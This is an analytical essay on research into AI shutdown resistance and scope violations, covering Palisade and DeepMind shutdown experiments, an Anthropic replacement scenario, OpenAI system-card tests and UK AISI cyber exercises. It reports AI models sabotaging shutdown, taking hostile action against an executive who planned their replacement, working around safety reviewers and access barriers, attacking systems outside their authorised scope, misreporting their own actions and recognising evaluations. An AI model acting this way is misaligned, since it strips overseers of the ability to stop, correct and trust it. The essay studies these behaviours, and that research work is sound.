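Palisade Research, which looks for dangerous behaviour in AI systems, released its first results in 2025. TechRepublic's *These AI Models From OpenAI Defy Shutdown Commands, Sabotage Scripts* (2025) reported that three OpenAI models, o3, codex-mini and o4-mini, had interfered with their own shutdown even after being explicitly told to comply.

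*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) summarises a later test of thirteen models by Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade. Each model worked through a list of maths problems, using a command to request each one. Partway through, it learned that its next request would shut it down. Schlatter and colleagues counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

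Adding an instruction to comply with shutdown reduced resistance to 2% in o3 and 0% in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance was still 67% when the instruction specified that it applied even if shutdown interfered with the task. Its resistance fell to 2% when the prompt said that the instruction took priority over all others. Because this last wording mainly added a priority ranking, Grok 4 had probably registered the earlier instructions too.

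Thorstad doubts that these results show much about dangerous situations. The tests used a single task with nothing harmful at stake, and most of the stubborn resistance came from Grok 4. He suggests that the results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. That is fair for the runs with an instruction to comply, but without one, o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4.

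### The dispute over ambiguous instructions

In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) report a similar experiment by Google DeepMind's interpretability team. They varied the instructions because they suspected the original ones didn't make clear to the models whether finishing the problems or accepting the shutdown mattered more.

| What the model was told | Models and runs | Immediate compliance |
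|---|---|---|
| Solve the problems; a shutdown notice arrives midway | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1,000 | 7% |
| The same, with advance warning that it must allow a shutdown | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1,000 | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence, and the model should keep requesting problems | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1,000; o3 and o4-mini, 500 | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1,000; o3 and o4-mini, 500 | 100% |
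| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the task | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1,000; o3 and o4-mini, 500 each | 100% |

The 7% is weak evidence of how obedient Gemini is, because nothing in that version told it to accept the shutdown. The measure was also stricter than Palisade's. Any action other than immediately requesting the next problem counted as a failure, so a model that looked around before complying would have failed. Gemini sometimes failed while trying to comply, making no request because it took this to be the way to accept a shutdown. The clarified version therefore also told it to keep going.

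A perfect score doesn't rule out occasional failures. With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, and with none in 500, as high as 0.6%. Rajamanoharan and Nanda don't claim that their wording would work elsewhere. They found that Palisade's clarified prompts worked less well than their own when tested in their set-up, which they took as further evidence that small changes in wording matter a great deal.

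The warning about replacement was meant to provoke any survival drive the model had. Thorstad instead interprets it as giving the model a reason for the shutdown, and lists it among the clarifications that removed resistance. But compliance was already at 100% before the warning was added, so this comparison can't show whether giving a reason increases compliance.

Palisade's researchers, like the DeepMind team, attribute the resistance mainly to a drive to complete tasks and not to a general wish to survive, so the two teams disagree less than the headlines suggested. One commenter on the DeepMind post disagrees more sharply, arguing that ambiguity doesn't explain the behaviour. In this commenter's view, the models recognise that a shutdown would prevent them from reaching their goal. Explicit instructions outweigh that consideration for now, but longer training on long tasks could change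 this. The reply is that a model that drops the behaviour when told to is much less worrying than one with its own goal that persists across tasks.

Another reader doubts that the advance warning was ambiguous, arguing that someone told before a quiz to let go of their pen if asked would not hide the pen. A member of the DeepMind team answers that the situation is more like an escape room where a voice announces that taking the key will end the game early. A player might reasonably conclude that the announcement is part of the game.

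Unclear priorities can't explain every case of resistance. In an Anthropic experiment, models acting as agents learned that a company planned to replace them. Most took hostile action against the executive responsible, even when they had no explicit goal and the replacement had the same aims. Anthropic's researchers could not say how much of this behavior came from a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning about the company's interests or suspicion of the set-up.

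### Why compliance rates do not settle the question

A simple calculation shows why different explanations can fit the same rate. Suppose that finishing the task is worth v to an agent, that disobeying a genuine order costs c, and that the agent gives probability p to the notice being a genuine order. It carries on if

v > p · c.

Suppose the value of continuing the task, v, is 1, and p is the probability the agent assigns to the order being genuine. An agent that is certain the order is genuine but assigns a penalty of only 0.9 to disobeying it carries on, because it values the task more. An agent that assigns a penalty of 3 but misjudges who has authority, and so sets p at 0.3, also carries on, because its expected penalty is again 0.9. So would an agent that never registered the notice, as if p were 0. A language model need not calculate anything like this, but an observer who sees only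 its choice still cannot tell which of these reasons explains it.

Telling the model that shutdown takes precedence could raise both p and c, so the jump to 100% doesn't show which was too low. Moving the shutdown to the end of the task reduces v to nearly zero. Full compliance in that condition is good evidence that the models could recognise a stop instruction and that any preference for continuing to run for its own sake was weak. It doesn't show whether resistance in the other conditions came from doubt about the order or attachment to the task, because neither gives an agent a reason to resist once the task is done.

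Whenever Gemini failed to comply after the advance warning, it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to complete its main task or at least save its progress. In 89% of those failures, it also suggested that the shutdown message might be part of the real challenge, compared with 33% of failures without the warning. Both the importance Gemini placed on its task and a misreading of the situation therefore seem to have contributed. The misreading was more common with the advance warning, which left less room for an innocent explanation.

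### Refusals and barriers in the middle of a task

Developers publish test results for new models in reports called system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. One test uses Auto-review, a second model that checks certain commands before they run. If Auto-review classifies a command as unsafe, it blocks the command and sends the agent a message not to try anything substantially similar. This is a true override, and the message identifies what blocked the action.

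At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get past the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by repeating a similar command. In a slightly updated version of the test, the rate was 7.3%. Astra did not try in either version.

A related test replaces the reviewer with barriers in the environment, such as a message denying access. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for another way to complete the task in 64% of runs, and Astra did so in 19%. Both models were much more persistent when they met a barrier than when a reviewer refused a command. An agent that distinguishes someone's decision from an obstacle to work around would be expected to behave this way. However, the difference could also come from the wording, because the reviewer tells the agent what it must not do next and many error messages don't include such an instruction. Only a comparison with identical wording could show whether the source of the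 message matters.

OpenAI also re-ran 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff in a simulated working environment. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI attributes such behaviour in coding mainly to eagerness to finish and an assumption that anything not explicitly forbidden is allowed. In two of its four published examples from Astra, a safeguard blocked what the user had asked for and Astra continued anyway. Because the safeguard reflected a decision by the organisation rather than the user, a model that treats the user as the only authority would behave this way without intending to disobey.

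Rules about when to ask permission helped the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, much more than Astra. In simulated office work, they reduced the rate of unintended outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases, from 18.8% to 8.0% of cases for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. Many of GPT-5.6 Sol's errors therefore came from not knowing, or not being reminded, when a decision belonged to someone else. Most of Astra's remaining errors must have another cause.

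*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Astra's results look like patches for particular failures. It claims that serious flags halved while minor ones stayed almost equally common. In OpenAI's figures, however, minor flags fell from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%. The suspicion of patching is harder to dismiss. OpenAI built the tests with refusals and barriers after Astra's training had ended, so Astra can't have been trained on those exact tests, but it could have been trained on similar situations.

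### Limits on where an agent may act

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, studies whether agents in cybersecurity exercises attack only the systems they are allowed to. In July 2026, some agents in its tests acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. The institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 attempts, according to the technical report quoted on programmer Simon Willison's blog. The institute knew of no resulting harm and was unsure how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people.

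The instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not. But according to OpenAI's account of the tests, the instructions did not specify how the agents could use the internet. The institute identified this gap as a possible contributing cause.

A later test of Astra, in a fully simulated environment, examined whether unclear limits caused this behaviour. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't specify whether internet use was within scope, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Unclear limits therefore account for most of the behaviour in this test, much as unclear priorities did in the shutdown experiments.

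In a set of runs likely to produce violations, Astra considered the limits in its written reasoning every time but often went on to violate them. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* describes further results from the institute, in which Astra completed an unsanctioned attack in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra sometimes judged an action to be out of scope and proceeded anyway, reasoning that it was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

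Astra's requests for permission show something similar. It tried to ask the user before certain actions in 81% of cases, so it had some representation of a decision that was someone else's to make. Yet in 27% of cases it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. It may have misjudged who had authority by mistaking these messages for approval, but that can't explain the cases in which its reasoning had identified them as automated.

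Astra also often considered whether the environment was simulated. If it violated limits only when it correctly believed that nobody could be harmed, the results would be weaker evidence about real systems. The institute has not determined whether this was the case. In earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their limits, so a model's belief that it is in a simulation does not reliably ensure that its violations are harmless.

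### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, did worse, and OpenAI announced in late September 2026 that it was shelving the model, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it fell short in staying within scope and describing its work to users. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a training incident on 20 September, after which OpenAI paused work on its most capable models, involved a different model.

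The published accounts give no rates for GPT-6.1 Astra, so nobody outside OpenAI can compare it with the earlier models. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* offers a clue to the cause. The new model had become better at finishing difficult tasks instead of giving up early, and Jain described a tension between that persistence and respect for limits. In the calculation above, training for persistence would raise v, so an agent would override more limits even if it understood them as well as before. The new model might also have learned to treat limits as ordinary obstacles. OpenAI planned to investigate.

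A model that misreports its actions also can't be relied on to confirm that it has stopped. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*, an opinion piece from November 2026, proposes "stand-down drills" that check whether an agent has stopped all activity and lost its access. It also recommends testing agents in teams, because about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately communicated with each other during a security test in July.

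### Where the order comes from

In the shutdown experiments, the stop notice appeared in a command's output. Developers train agents to distrust instructions that arrive this way because outsiders can plant them in web pages and files, an attack called prompt injection. OpenAI reports that Astra withstood 99.79% of such attacks in one internal test. An agent trained this way might reasonably ignore a genuine stop notice unless the user had vouched for it beforehand. Consistent with this, Gemini's compliance rose from 7% to 84% when the user warned it in advance. However, the warning was also the first time Gemini was told to comply.

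Such training may have other side effects. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports an incident that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November 2026, in which an agent wrote programs to send copies of outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran the programs. OpenAI was uncertain of the cause but suspected that training against prompt injection might be responsible.

To test whether an agent ignores stop instructions because it misjudges their authority, an experimenter could put the same instruction in the user's message, the developer's instructions and a command's output. If compliance depended strongly on where the instruction appeared, misjudged authority would be a better explanation than attachment to the task, because the task is the same in all three cases.

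### Written reasoning and internal measurements

Besides observing behaviour, these studies mostly examine the model's chain of thought, the text it writes before it acts. Rajamanoharan and Nanda read Gemini's reasoning but did not measure its activations. OpenAI used a second model to search Astra's reasoning for signs that it was behaving well because of how it expected to be graded, and acknowledges that the second model's judgements do not establish what caused the behaviour.

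Written reasoning is also becoming a less dependable guide. In OpenAI's comparison of its newer models, Astra followed instructions to write its reasoning in a particular way in 60.9% of cases of moderate length, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was also less likely to mention its own misbehaviour. Apollo Research tested a near-final version of Astra and found that its reasoning referred to being evaluated in 50.6% of samples at maximum effort. Apollo therefore concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way.

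OpenAI is investigating activation-based methods as an alternative. One reader of the DeepMind post suggests looking for a direction in a model's activations that represents avoiding shutdown, and checking whether some prompts shift the activations further along it. That would test for a drive against shutdown, but not for how the model interprets the instruction to stop.

A more direct method would be to train a probe on identically worded stop messages, some of which the model has good reason to accept and others to dismiss, and apply it to runs where the agent carried on. If the probe classifies the message as a genuine order, the agent probably weighed it against the task. If it classifies the message as one to dismiss, the agent probably misjudged who had authority. If the activations look the same as when no message arrived, the agent may not have registered the message. The experimenter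 would then have to edit the activations behind the probe's classification and see whether the agent stops, since recognition may not affect behaviour. Models that recognised inserted text as foreign were hardly more likely to resist it.
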